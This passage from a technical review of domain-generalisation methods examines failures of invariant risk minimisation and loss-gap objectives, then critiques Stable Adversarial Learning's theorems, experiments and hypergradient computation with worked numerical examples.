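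The gap objective can also fail on this problem. With $\alpha=1$, $R$ is 0.167 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the shape predictor, because the two training environments are so similar that relying on colour incurs only a small penalty. The shape predictor becomes a minimum of $R$ only when $\alpha$ reaches 5.5, whereas 1/6 was enough in the first version of the two-environment example. A value of $\alpha$ that works on one dataset may therefore not work on another.

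Kamath and colleagues also show that solving the full IRM problem, without the simplification, can lead to a poor choice when there is more than one invariant predictor. In their example, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,u$, where $u$ varies by environment, so its training loss is lower if $u$ is negative in all the training environments. The loss gap between environments provides information that IRM does not use here. If $u$ is −0.10 and −0.15 in training, minimising $R$ selects the predictor with constant loss when $\alpha$ exceeds 2.5.

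IRM is also sensitive to sampling error. In a three-environment version of the problem, Kamath and colleagues imitated a finite sample by changing the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point. Under the exact constraint, IRM then returned the zero predictor. A moderate penalty can be less sensitive, but there is no principled way to set its strength.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM recovers the right predictor in their linear classification model if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer environments, IRM relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the right one. For images, the unstable features could easily have hundreds of dimensions. In the non-linear case, they construct a predictor that nearly satisfies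 the IRM objective and matches the right predictor on almost all training data, but has close to zero accuracy when the correlations reverse. They extend these results to penalties on the variance of the losses, such as the one in V-REx.

A recent example concerns the gap directly. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, compare three classifiers on two source environments and a target:

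| Classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target | $R$ ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable variable | 1% | 4% | 49% | 0.055 |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| A stable effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% | 0.06 |

The classifier that fails on the target narrowly scores best on $R$. (The set-up implies that its error in the second source is 2% rather than 4%, which would make its gap even smaller.) A larger $\alpha$ would select the third classifier, which is the best on the target although it uses no cause of the outcome. An even larger $\alpha$ would select the causal classifier, giving a 20% error for no benefit. So a classifier with a small gap between sources can still fail badly on the target, and one with no gap can do worse there than one with a small gap.

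The experimental results are also mixed. Krueger and colleagues trained on the coloured digits in two environments, where colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time. They report test accuracies of 68.7% for V-REx, 66.9% for IRM, 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ordinary training. A classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. Group DRO fails because colour usually agrees with the label in both training environments. V-REx can succeed with only two environments because colour is binary, which makes the loss a linear rather than quadratic function of how often colour and label disagree.

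The settings behind these impressive differences came from earlier work that had chosen them using the test environment. Krueger and colleagues also ran DomainBed, a benchmark suite, with settings chosen on data from the training environments. On its version of the coloured digits, V-REx reached 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%. On three other image datasets, V-REx scored 77.9%, 85.8% and 66.7%, compared with 77.4%, 85.7% and 67.5% for ordinary training. The difficulty seems to lie largely in choosing the penalty strength without seeing the test environment.

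### Replies and repairs

Defenders of invariance mostly respond to the counterexamples by specifying when it should work. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) restates the general argument that, unlike a probability, which belongs to one distribution, an invariant relation holds across many, so a predictor built on the mechanism behind $y$ should work in unseen environments. This is a good argument for seeking such a predictor, but the counterexamples concern whether a particular penalty finds one from a few environments.

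*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states that the method depends on spurious correlations varying across the training environments while the useful relation stays fixed. The experiments therefore use environments built with different strengths of each spurious correlation. This is a fair test of the method, but success there doesn't show that the method would work on data from three hospitals that happened to share it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, also notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors.

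One can try to check the environments in advance. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information the inputs carry about which environment they came from, and argues that a variance penalty has nothing to penalise if they carry none. This is right under covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and outcome is the same everywhere, because environments with the same input distribution are then identical. The argument can fail when that relation varies. In Kamath and colleagues' two-input problem, each colour is equally common in every environment, so testing features one at a time finds no difference between environments, but the losses differ because the relation between colour and label does. A better check for unstable variables is to regress the outcome on each variable separately within each environment and compare the coefficients.

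*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) studies how the penalties behave during training by expanding them around the zero predictor. For a model with a single coefficient $b$ and loss $-c_e b+\tfrac12 q_e b^2$ plus a constant, the IRM penalty is the average of $(-c_e b+q_e b^2)^2$ over environments. It is zero at $b=0$, rises, and falls back to zero at the optimum if all environments share it. A strong penalty can therefore trap training near zero. With $c_e=q_e=1$, a trap exists for every penalty weight $\gamma$ above 4, and with $\gamma=100$, gradient descent from zero stops at about $b=0.005$ instead of 1. A penalty on differences in loss does not create this trap in this case, because the losses stay equal as $b$ moves from 0 to 1.

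*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) starts from the bilevel form of IRM and tries to repair it by extrapolating beyond the training distributions, much as risk extrapolation does with the losses. Extrapolation can magnify differences between the training environments but cannot reveal a variable that stayed the same across all of them.

### Using the gap only to choose the set

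Most of these failures occur when training searches over all models for one with equal losses. A method that learns an uncertainty set uses $R$ only to choose among the models that robust training returns for different sets, and this restriction can help a great deal.

In the difficult case, $a=1$ in 90% of the data and $a=0.5$ in the rest. Minimising $R$ over all predictors failed there for every $\alpha$, because (0.88, 0.55) has equal losses and a lower average than the stable predictor. But no penalty of the form used above can produce (0.88, 0.55). When a model trained on the pooled data has $\theta_v=0.55$, its $\theta_s$ is at most 0.47, because using $v$ to predict $y$ reduces the weight that training puts on $s$. Among the models that penalised training can return, $R$ with $\alpha=1$ selects about (0.84, 0.17), which has a loss of 0.66 if $a=-0.5$, compared with 1.05 for the unrestricted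 minimum. With $\alpha$ of at least 1.5, minimising $R$ puts no penalty on $s$ and removes $v$.

The restriction does not exclude the model that $R$ chose under unequal noise, because penalised training can return that model. The gap also cannot reveal a variable that behaves the same in every training environment, however one searches. Using a neural network in the inner problem makes many more models reachable, which gives the objective more ways to equalise the losses for the wrong reason.

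## Stable Adversarial Learning step by step

Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL) trains a model against a Wasserstein ball and learns the ball's covariate weights from the loss gap between training environments. Liu and colleagues published it at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2021. *Invariant Adversarial Learning for Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had already described the method under another name. *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021; last revised November 2022) is a longer version with added theorems and experiments. SAL is worth checking in detail because it is the most fully documented method of its kind.

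### Stable and unstable covariates

SAL assumes that the inputs split into a stable group $S$ and an unstable group $V$ such that, in every environment $e$,

$$\mathbb E[Y^e\mid S=s,V=v]=\mathbb E[Y^e\mid S=s]=\mathbb E[Y\mid S=s].$$

The first equality requires the unstable inputs to add no information about the outcome once we know the stable ones. The second requires the relation between the stable inputs and the outcome to be the same in every environment. In Liu and colleagues' example of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, the bird is stable and the background is not. If the adversary alters the bird and keeps the label, the model may train on a wrong label, whereas altering the background leaves the label correct. The algorithm has to infer which inputs are unstable solely from how the losses differ between environments. Liu and colleagues concede that if all the training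 environments share the same bias, it is nearly impossible to protect the model from it.

The paper's own toy data do not satisfy the assumption. They consist of

$$y=5s+s^2+\varepsilon_1,\qquad v=a\,y+\varepsilon_2,$$

where $s$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are normal with mean zero and (reading the printed numbers as variances) variances 0.5, 0.1 and 1. The strength $a$ differs by environment. Because $y$ causes $v$, the value of $v$ carries information about the noise $\varepsilon_1$ even when we know $s$. With $a=1$, the ideal prediction from both inputs is $f(s)+0.09\,(v-f(s))$, where $f(s)=5s+s^2$. With $a=-0.1$, the factor 0.09 becomes −0.01. The first equality therefore fails, though not by much.

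A linear model relies on $v$ far more than this because $v$ makes up for its missing $s^2$ term. Least squares without an intercept gives $v$ a coefficient of 0.46 in the environment with $a=1$. Most of the reliance on the unstable variable in the toy data therefore comes from the missing term, and a model that included it would need robust training much less.

A second set of simulated data makes $v$ unstable by selection, keeping examples whose $v$ is close to $f(s)$ or $-f(s)$. The probability of keeping an example depends on $s$ and $v$ but not on the noise in $y$, so the assumption holds exactly. In a third set, $y$ again causes the unstable variables, and this violates the assumption more than in the first set. With typical values of the random coefficients, a perfect model of the third set's first training environment could use the five unstable variables to remove about four fifths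 of the noise that the stable ones leave.

The algorithm can still work on such data because it never uses the assumption directly. But the theory assumes that the stable predictor is the best predictor in each environment, which is no longer true for such data.

### The two objectives

SAL puts the covariate weights inside the square, so the transport cost is $c_w(x,x')=\sum_j\big(w_j(x_j-x'_j)\big)^2$, with an infinite price for changing $y$. Written as a bilevel problem, the method is

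$$\min_{w\in\mathcal W}\;R(\theta^*(w))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(w)\in\arg\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,W_{c_w}(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

where $R$ is the average of the environment losses plus $\alpha$ times the largest gap between any two of them. The set $\mathcal W$ contains all weight vectors whose smallest entry is exactly 1.

The paper prints the two problems the other way round, with the robust training objective on top and the choice of $w$ as the constraint. In the usual bilevel notation, that would make $w$ the inner variable. Taken literally, the printed constraint excludes no weight vector, because the environment losses don't depend on $w$ when $\theta$ is fixed, so every $w$ minimises $R$. Later the notation changes to $R(\theta(w))$, which only makes sense if $w$ is the outer variable and the trained model depends on it.

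The inner problem pools all the training data, so if 95% of the examples come from one environment, robust training mostly fits that environment. Only the outer objective treats the environments equally.

### The algorithm line by line

For the reasons that Sinha and colleagues gave, SAL replaces the radius $\rho$ with a fixed penalty multiplier $\lambda$. All the weights start at 1, which gives an ordinary ball. Each round then goes as follows:

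1. **Ascent on the inputs.** Copy the training inputs and take $m$ gradient steps $\tilde x\leftarrow\tilde x+\varepsilon_x\nabla_{\tilde x}\{\ell(\theta;\tilde x,y)-\lambda\,c_w(\tilde x,x)\}$ on every example.
2. **Descent on the model.** Take one gradient step on $\theta$ using the loss at the perturbed inputs. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times, starting each ascent from the original inputs.
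3. **Evaluation.** Compute $R(\theta)$ from the unperturbed examples of each environment.
4. **Update of the weights.** Take $T_w$ steps $w\leftarrow w-\varepsilon_w\nabla_w R$, where the gradient is an approximation built from quantities stored during steps 1 and 2.
5. **Projection.** Replace $w$ with the nearest vector in $\mathcal W$.

The $T_w$ steps in line 4 are equivalent to one longer step. The model isn't retrained and the stored quantities don't change between steps, so every step has the same direction and length.

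The projection raises any weight below 1 to 1. If all the weights exceed 1, it lowers the smallest one to 1 and leaves the rest alone, so $(1.5,3)$ becomes $(1,3)$. (Dividing by the smallest weight would give $(1,2)$.)

For a linear model with absolute error, which is the loss in the toy experiment, the ascent has an exact solution. The adversary moves variable $j$ by $|\theta_j|/(2\lambda w_j^2)$, in whichever direction increases the error, and the robust objective becomes

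$$\frac1n\sum_i|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+\frac{1}{4\lambda}\sum_j\frac{\theta_j^2}{w_j^2}.$$

Suppose both coefficients are 1, the weights are 10 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. The adversary then moves the first variable by 0.005 and the second by 0.5, so a weight of 10 reduces the movement a hundredfold.

No weight in the formula can be lower than 1, so the penalty on an unstable coefficient is at most $\theta_v^2/(4\lambda)$, however well the algorithm sorts the covariates. The earlier two-environment example used a penalty of the same form, with a factor of 10 in place of $1/(4\lambda)$. Protecting $s$ completely in that example reduced the coefficient on $v$ from 0.36 to 0.04. With a factor of 0.1, it would fall only to 0.34. So $\lambda$ still has to be chosen well, and SAL doesn't learn it.

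With squared error, $\lambda$ also has a lower limit, because the worst-case loss is finite only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\sum_j\theta_j^2/w_j^2$. At the starting weights, a coefficient of 5 on a stable variable requires a $\lambda$ above 25, which is far too high to discourage a small coefficient on $v$. With a lower $\lambda$, the model must keep all its coefficients small until the weights on the stable variables have grown.

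### Testing the theorems

The first theorem describes what training with a fixed $\lambda$ guarantees. Let $P^*$ be the distribution that the adversary reaches, and let $\hat\rho$ be its distance from the training data. The theorem as printed is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_{c_w}(P,\hat P_n)\le\hat\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\lambda]+\lambda\hat\rho=\mathbb E_{P^*}[\ell]+\lambda\hat\rho ,$$

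where $\phi_\lambda$ is the per-example worst case after subtracting the transport penalty.

The last term should not be there. By definition, the average of $\phi_\lambda$ is $\mathbb E_{P^*}[\ell]-\lambda\hat\rho$, so adding $\lambda\hat\rho$ gives $\mathbb E_{P^*}[\ell]$. For example, with one training point at 0, the loss $z$, squared distance as the cost, and $\lambda=0.5$, the adversary maximises $z-0.5z^2$ by moving the point to 1, so $\hat\rho=1$. The worst-case loss within that radius and the middle expression, $0.5+0.5$, both equal 1, but the last expression equals 1.5.

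The slip does not change the theorem's conclusion that the model is protected within the radius the adversary actually reached, provided the ascent finds the true maximum. Sinha and colleagues had already obtained a bound that is tight at this radius, and it also applies to SAL for any fixed $w$.

#### A smaller set

Liu and colleagues regard the second theorem as their main theoretical contribution. They prove that the learned set is strictly smaller than the ordinary ball of the same radius, yet extends just as far in the variables with weight 1. The short proof uses the fact that weights of at least 1 never reduce the distance between distributions, so any distribution within $\rho$ of the training data under the weighted distance is also within $\rho$ under the unweighted one.

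(One of the conditions for strictness contains another apparent slip. It requires a distribution that lies at distance zero from the training data and yet differs from them. The surrounding text suggests that the distance should be $\rho$.)

The theorem holds for any weights that satisfy the normalisation, including weights that protect the wrong variable. In the two-environment example, the set also shrinks if we protect the unstable variable $v$ instead of $s$. The trained model is then about $(0.04, 0.66)$, and its loss in the small environment is 2.76, compared with 1.01 for pooled least squares. A smaller set is an improvement only if it leaves out the right distributions, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

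#### Unlimited weights on stable covariates

The third theorem concerns linear regression. In it, $\delta_S$ is the most that the unstable variables can lower the loss in any environment, and every model that uses those variables has a loss gap greater than $\delta_V$. If $\alpha>\delta_S/\delta_V$, the minimiser of $R$ doesn't use the unstable variables, because they would lower the average loss by at most $\delta_S$ and add more than $\alpha\,\delta_V$ to the gap term.

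This argument requires the stable predictor to have no gap, which the condition on $\delta_V$ makes impossible. Losses change continuously with the coefficients, so a model with a tiny coefficient on $v$ has almost the same gap as one that doesn't use $v$. If all models that use $v$ have a gap above $\delta_V$, the stable predictor must have a gap of at least $\delta_V$, so the comparison fails.

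Measuring both effects per unit of $\theta_v$ gives a workable version, at least near the stable predictor. In the two-environment example with strengths 1 and −0.5, a small coefficient on $v$ lowers the average loss at a rate of 0.25 and raises the gap at a rate of 1.5. The ratio, 1/6, is the threshold for $\alpha$ found earlier. The local ratio isn't enough in general, since no $\alpha$ was large enough with strengths 1 and 0.5.

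According to the theorem, robust training leads to the stable predictor when the radius $\rho$ goes to infinity, the weights on unstable variables stay at 1, and the weights on stable variables grow faster than $\rho^2$. No finite weight on a stable variable is optimal, which is one source of the instability in alternating updates.

The proof uses the regression penalty $\rho\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2/w_j}$ (leaving out the outcome's own entry). With the weights inside the norm, as SAL defines them, the penalty should be

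$$\rho\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2/w_j^2}.$$

With one input, a coefficient of 1, a weight of 10 and $\rho=1$, the adversary can move the input by 0.1, which changes the prediction by 0.1. The corrected penalty equals this change, while the printed one is 0.32. The conclusion still holds after the correction, because both penalties vanish as the stable weights grow. The stable weights then only have to grow faster than $\rho$.

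An infinite radius isn't necessary either. When $s$ is fully protected, the fixed-radius penalty becomes $\rho|\theta_v|$, and a finite $\rho$ can make $\theta_v$ exactly zero. But the algorithm fixes $\lambda$, not $\rho$, and its penalty on $\theta_v$ is quadratic, so $\theta_v$ generally ends up small but not zero. The theorem therefore describes a somewhat different procedure from the one Liu and colleagues ran.

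The remaining theorems bound the worst-case loss around the true training distribution by the robust training loss plus terms that shrink as the sample size grows. These bounds hold for a transport cost fixed in advance, so they do not account for SAL choosing the cost's weights using the same examples.

### The toy experiment

The toy data have 180 training examples with $a=1$ and 20 with $a=-0.1$. The nine test environments run from $a=-2$ to $a=2$ in steps of 0.5. Liu and colleagues compared SAL with ordinary training and with distributionally robust training over an ordinary Wasserstein ball. Both baselines pooled the 200 examples.

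Ordinary training relied heavily on $v$ and did poorly when $a$ changed. The ordinary ball gave more even errors but a higher average error. As its radius grew from 0 to 20, both coefficients shrank towards zero. SAL reduced the coefficient on $v$ but barely changed the one on $s$, and its errors were the lowest on average and the most even. SAL behaved as it should, and the comparison with the ordinary ball illustrates over-pessimism well.

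However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned set, because SAL is the only one of the three methods that uses the environment labels and gives the small environment equal weight. The table shows how much equal weighting would achieve by itself. It gives the expected squared error for linear models without an intercept, averaged over the nine test environments and assuming unlimited training data in the same proportions.

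| Model | Coefficient on $s$ | Coefficient on $v$ | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, pooled 90/10 | 3.92 | 0.24 | 2.79 |
| Least squares, environments weighted equally | 4.83 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Stable predictor | 5 | 0 | 0.85 |

Equal weighting, without any adversary, moves the predictor 93% of the way from pooled least squares to the stable predictor. The paper used absolute error and only 200 examples, so its figures would differ, but a reweighted baseline would probably still have come close to SAL here.

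### Selection bias

The selection experiments are harder. The outcome depends on a linear function of the stable variables plus the product of three of them, but all the methods fit a linear model. A parameter $r$ sets the strength and sign of the relation between the outcome and the unstable variable. In the main setting, this relation is strong and positive in 1,900 of the 2,000 training examples, and weak and negative in the other 100 ($r=-1.1$). The ten test environments use values of $r$ from −3 to 3.

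Each entry in the table is the average test error, followed in brackets by the standard deviation across the test environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has two columns because the versions of the paper give different results for it.

| Main environment | Ordinary training | Ordinary ball | IRM, 2020 version | IRM, longer version | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=1.5$ | 0.484 (0.058) | 0.482 (0.044) | 0.494 (0.083) | 0.475 (0.014) | 0.450 (0.019) |
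| $r=1.7$ | 0.561 (0.124) | 0.550 (0.114) | 0.537 (0.133) | 0.464 (0.015) | 0.449 (0.015) |
| $r=2.0$ | 0.572 (0.140) | 0.532 (0.112) | 0.596 (0.191) | 0.477 (0.015) | 0.452 (0.017) |
| $r=2.0$, three unstable variables | 0.466 (0.105) | 0.459 (0.095) | – | 0.458 (0.008) | 0.411 (0.015) |

SAL clearly beats ordinary training and robust training with the ordinary ball, but its lead over IRM depends on how thoroughly IRM is tuned. In the 2020 version, the search over penalty strengths stopped at 0.9. The longer version extended it to 10,000, and for $r=2.0$ IRM's average error fell from 0.596 to 0.477. The other methods' figures stayed the same, so SAL's lead shrank from 0.144 to 0.025. Across the four settings in the table, the better-tuned IRM's errors are also at least as even as SAL's.

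The longer version lists search ranges for the baselines but none for SAL's $\alpha$ or $\lambda$, which leaves SAL's tuning less clear. It reports averages over ten runs without their spread, so we can't tell how reliable a lead of 0.025 is.

The weakly penalised IRM results support SAL in one respect. The IRM objective sums the environment losses, so it weights the environments equally whatever their size. With a weak penalty, it is close to plain reweighted training, and in these experiments it did about as badly as pooled training. Equal weighting therefore seems much less effective here than in the toy data, which makes sense because the relation in the small environment is too weak to cancel the one in the large environment. A direct test of reweighting would still have been useful.

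#### A classification version

To show over-pessimism in a classifier, Liu and colleagues turned the outcome into a yes-or-no label. They measured confidence as the average probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts, so 0.5 means it always gives both classes equal probability.

| Radius | Ordinary ball, accuracy | Ordinary ball, confidence | SAL, accuracy | SAL, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
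| 0.01 | 76.5% | 0.702 | 79.9% | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | 58.1% | 0.585 | 81.2% | 0.785 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 0.529 | 81.8% | 0.811 |
| 10 | 36.1% | 0.504 | 82.4% | 0.817 |

They interpret the bottom row as random guessing by the ordinary ball, but its 36.1% accuracy is well below the 50% that guessing between two equally common classes would give. The ball has shrunk the model until it has almost no confidence, and the little signal left is misleading on the test data. The model has probably lost most of its reliance on the stable variables while keeping some on the unstable one.

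### When the outcome causes the unstable variables

In the third simulation, the unstable variables are noisy copies of the outcome. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in the three training environments, and between 3 and 15 in the seven test environments, where they are nearly useless for prediction. The table averages the reported errors separately over the training and test environments, for 15 runs.

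| Method | 5 stable, 5 unstable: training | test | 9 stable, 1 unstable: training | test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.309 | 0.668 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary ball | 0.337 | 0.925 | 0.315 | 0.506 |
| IRM | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.314 | 0.363 |
| SAL | 0.328 | 0.415 | 0.287 | 0.289 |

With five unstable variables, SAL does much better than ordinary training in the test environments. It does slightly worse in the training environments, as expected, because it gives up variables that help there. IRM comes close to SAL, with lower error in the nearest test environment (0.345 against 0.358) and higher error in the most distant one (0.504 against 0.458). With a single unstable variable, SAL has a clearer lead, and its error is almost the same in all ten environments.

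With five unstable variables, the ordinary ball has an error of 0.282 in the first training environment, practically the same as ordinary training. Its error rises to 1.165 in the last test environment, compared with 0.824 for ordinary training. We would expect this pattern from a model that relies *more* on the unstable variables. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to over-pessimism, but that doesn't fit very well, because an over-pessimistic model would predict poorly in every environment.

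The size of the coefficients may explain why. The coefficients needed to predict the outcome have a typical squared length of about 10 for the stable variables, but only about 2 for the unstable ones. An ordinary ball weights all inputs equally and penalises long coefficient vectors, so it favours inputs that can predict the outcome with small coefficients, which here are the unstable variables. This bias is a stronger argument for learning the weights than over-pessimism alone.

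### Houses and incomes

The first real dataset contains houses sold in King County, Washington, in 2014 and 2015. The task is to predict a house's price from 17 variables. Houses are grouped into environments by year of construction. The methods were trained on two environments, houses built from 1900 to 1909 and from 1910 to 1919, and tested on houses built as late as 2015. SAL had the lowest average error, and its error varied least across periods. It did slightly worse than training with the ordinary ball in the earliest periods and better than all the baselines in later ones.

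The year of construction is also one of the 17 inputs. A linear model that learns the coefficient for this input from a range of twenty years has to extrapolate by almost a century for the newest houses. Ordinary training may fail largely because of this variable, and SAL may succeed by shrinking the variable's coefficient. Repeating the test without the year of construction would show how much of SAL's gain reflects changes in how the other features relate to price.

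The two accounts of this experiment describe the validation data differently. The 2020 version tunes on 100 houses from the following decade, which gives every method some information about the shift. The longer version redefines periods as roughly two decades long and uses 100 houses from "the second period". Elsewhere, it describes the validation data as a random sample from the training environments, so it is unclear whether tuning used newer houses.

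The second dataset, Adult, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Demographic attributes divide it into ten environments. All the methods trained on 693 people from the first environment and 200 from the second, with another 100 from both for validation. SAL had a slightly higher error rate than the baselines in the first environment and lower error rates in the eight environments absent from training. This is close to the use SAL was designed for, with weights on individual attributes and a moderate imbalance. But the ordinary baselines again pooled the data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the learned set from the benefit of using environment labels.

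Covariate weights are harder to use on images such as the waterbird photographs. Each weight applies to one pixel in one colour channel, but the same pixel can show the bird in one photograph and the background in another. Separate pixel weights therefore cannot protect the bird from perturbation while letting the background change. Weights on learned features might work better, but only if those features separate the bird from the background.

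### Later work

The lead author's next approach to over-pessimism dropped both covariate weights and environment labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) derives the shape of the uncertainty set from the training data alone. It builds on the common observation that high-dimensional data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. A Wasserstein adversary can move points off that surface, where no realistic example would be. An f-divergence adversary keeps the points in place but can concentrate probability on isolated noisy ones.

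Their method therefore connects each training example to its nearest neighbours, and lets probability flow only along these connections:

1. Build the nearest-neighbour graph once, before training.
2. Give every example the same probability.
3. Let probability flow along each connection towards the example with the higher loss, at a rate proportional to the difference in loss. A small entropy term keeps the distribution from concentrating too much.
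4. Stop after a set number of steps, update the model on the reweighted examples, and return to step 2 to recompute the flow.

Suppose three examples form a chain and have losses of 0, 1 and 5. With equal starting probabilities, connections of weight 1 and a step size of 0.01, the first flow moves 0.0033 of probability from the first example to the second and 0.0133 from the second to the third. The probabilities become 0.330, 0.323 and 0.347. An example with a high loss but only weak connections to its neighbours would gain very little probability, which is how the method limits the influence of outliers.

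The number of flow steps determines the radius, which, as with SAL, the user doesn't set directly. As the flow time increases, the gap in loss between the distribution the flow reaches and the true worst case at that radius shrinks exponentially, as a proportion of the largest possible increase in loss.

This set is learned differently, because the graph depends only on the data. No outer objective adjusts it to improve the trained model, so there is no hypergradient and no risk of unbounded weights. But the adversary can only reweight recorded examples. If the graph has every possible connection and no distance limit, the method reduces to training against a Kullback–Leibler ball, to which the pessimistic results of Hu and colleagues apply. The graph also doesn't show which variables change between hospitals or decades. A misleading background that occurs in most of the training photographs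 is part of the data's geometry, and the construction doesn't identify it as unstable. The listed baselines are ordinary training, a Wasserstein ball and two f-divergence balls, so these experiments don't show whether the new set is better than SAL's.

*Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu et al., 2023; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024) revises the diagnosis again, identifying too much attention to noisy examples as a probable root cause of over-pessimism. It uses the geometry of the data to reduce the influence of these examples in regression. This explanation is compatible with the one behind SAL, since an uncertainty set can allow both implausible changes to stable inputs and too much weight on noise. But it suggests that correcting the covariate weights would solve only part of the problem.

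Other groups, such as Wang and colleagues, have worked on the transport cost or the size of the uncertainty set, but they have not directly extended SAL. No independent group seems to have published a re-test of SAL, so the evidence for its performance still comes from its designers.

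## Computing the gradient with respect to the set

To learn the uncertainty set by gradient descent, we need the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the outer objective $R$ with respect to the covariate weights, taken through the trained model. Raising one covariate's weight weakens the adversary's perturbation of that covariate, which slightly changes the trained model and therefore its loss in each environment. We could measure this effect by changing each weight in turn and retraining, but that takes one training run per weight at every outer step. Most methods therefore try to calculate the effect instead of retraining for each weight.

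### Implicit differentiation

Let $G(\theta,w)$ be the inner objective, meaning the worst-case or penalised training loss for covariate weights $w$. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so $G_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model. Suppose $G$ is smooth and strongly convex in $\theta$, so that training has a single solution $\theta^*(w)$. The derivation takes three steps:

1. At the solution the gradient is zero, $G_\theta(\theta^*(w),w)=0$.
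2. This holds for every $w$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $w$ is zero as well. With $H=G_{\theta\theta}$, the matrix of second derivatives or Hessian, we get $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}+G_{\theta w}=0$.
3. Solving for $d\theta^*/dw$ and applying the chain rule to $R$ gives

$$\frac{dR}{dw}=R_w-G_{w\theta}\,H^{-1}R_\theta .$$

The mixed derivative $G_{w\theta}$ measures how much a change in the weights $w$ changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model parameters $\theta$. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the trained parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply. The vector $R_\theta$ converts the parameter change into a change in $R$. For the loss gap, the direct term $R_w$ is zero, because $R$ uses the unperturbed data.

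If the outer objective were the same as the inner objective, $R_\theta$ would be zero at the trained model and, by the envelope theorem, only $G_w$ would remain. This makes the worst-case loss very easy to differentiate, but following the resulting gradient collapses the uncertainty set.

### The derivatives in the two-environment example

In the earlier example with strengths 1 and −0.5, the inner objective is the pooled squared error plus $10\,(\theta_s^2/w_s^2+\theta_v^2/w_v^2)$. With both weights at 1, the trained model is $(0.083,\,0.101)$. The second environment has the higher loss, so with $\alpha=1$ the outer objective is $R=-\tfrac12L_1+\tfrac32L_{-0.5}$. The ingredients are

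$$H=\begin{pmatrix}22&1.7\\1.7&23.775\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_\theta=\begin{pmatrix}-2.087\\3.606\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_{\theta w}=\begin{pmatrix}-3.323&0\\0&-4.053\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $G_{\theta w}$ are $-40\,\theta_j$. Solving $Hu=R_\theta$ gives $u=(-0.1072,\,0.1593)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dR}{dw_s}=3.323\times(-0.1072)\approx-0.36,\qquad \frac{dR}{dw_v}=4.053\times0.1593\approx+0.65 .$$

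Descent therefore raises the weight on the stable variable $s$. It would also lower the weight on the unstable variable $v$, but the lower bound of 1 prevents this. After one step of size 1 and the projection, the weights are $(1.36,\,1)$, and retraining reduces $R$ from 1.70 to 1.57.

Retraining also confirms the derivatives. Raising $w_s$ to 1.01 changes $R$ from 1.7028 to 1.6993, a slope of about −0.36, and raising $w_v$ to 1.01 changes it to 1.7093, a slope of about +0.65. The derivatives of the inner objective are −0.14 and −0.21, so descent on the worst-case loss would raise both weights.

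If an exact adversary replaces the quadratic penalty, the inner objective becomes the pooled squared error divided by $1-\sum_j\theta_j^2/(\lambda w_j^2)$. At $\lambda=10$ the derivatives are about −0.20 and +0.08. Their signs are unchanged, but the trained model becomes $(0.66,\,0.37)$, because a multiplier of 10 penalises perturbations heavily and so regularises only weakly.

### Differentiating through the adversary

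Unlike the model update, the hypergradient requires the derivative of the adversary's response, because it contains second derivatives of the worst-case loss.

Take the cost with weights inside the square, and let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of the weights. The worst perturbation $\hat x$ of an example $x$ satisfies $\ell_x(\theta;\hat x,y)=2\lambda W^2(\hat x-x)$. Differentiating this condition gives

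$$\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial\theta}=K^{-1}\ell_{x\theta},\qquad \frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial w}=-4\lambda K^{-1}\operatorname{Diag}\big(w\odot(\hat x-x)\big),\qquad K=2\lambda W^2-\ell_{xx},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The two matrices in the hypergradient are then averages over the training examples:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i\big(\ell_{\theta\theta}+\ell_{\theta x}K^{-1}\ell_{x\theta}\big),\qquad G_{\theta w}=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_{\theta x}\frac{\partial\hat x_i}{\partial w}.$$

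The second part of $H$ arises because the adversary reacts when the model changes. The formulas require $K$ to be positive definite, which follows from the strong concavity condition of Sinha and colleagues. When $\lambda$ is close to the smallest value that meets this condition, $K$ is nearly singular and the derivatives become very large.

### Solving the linear system

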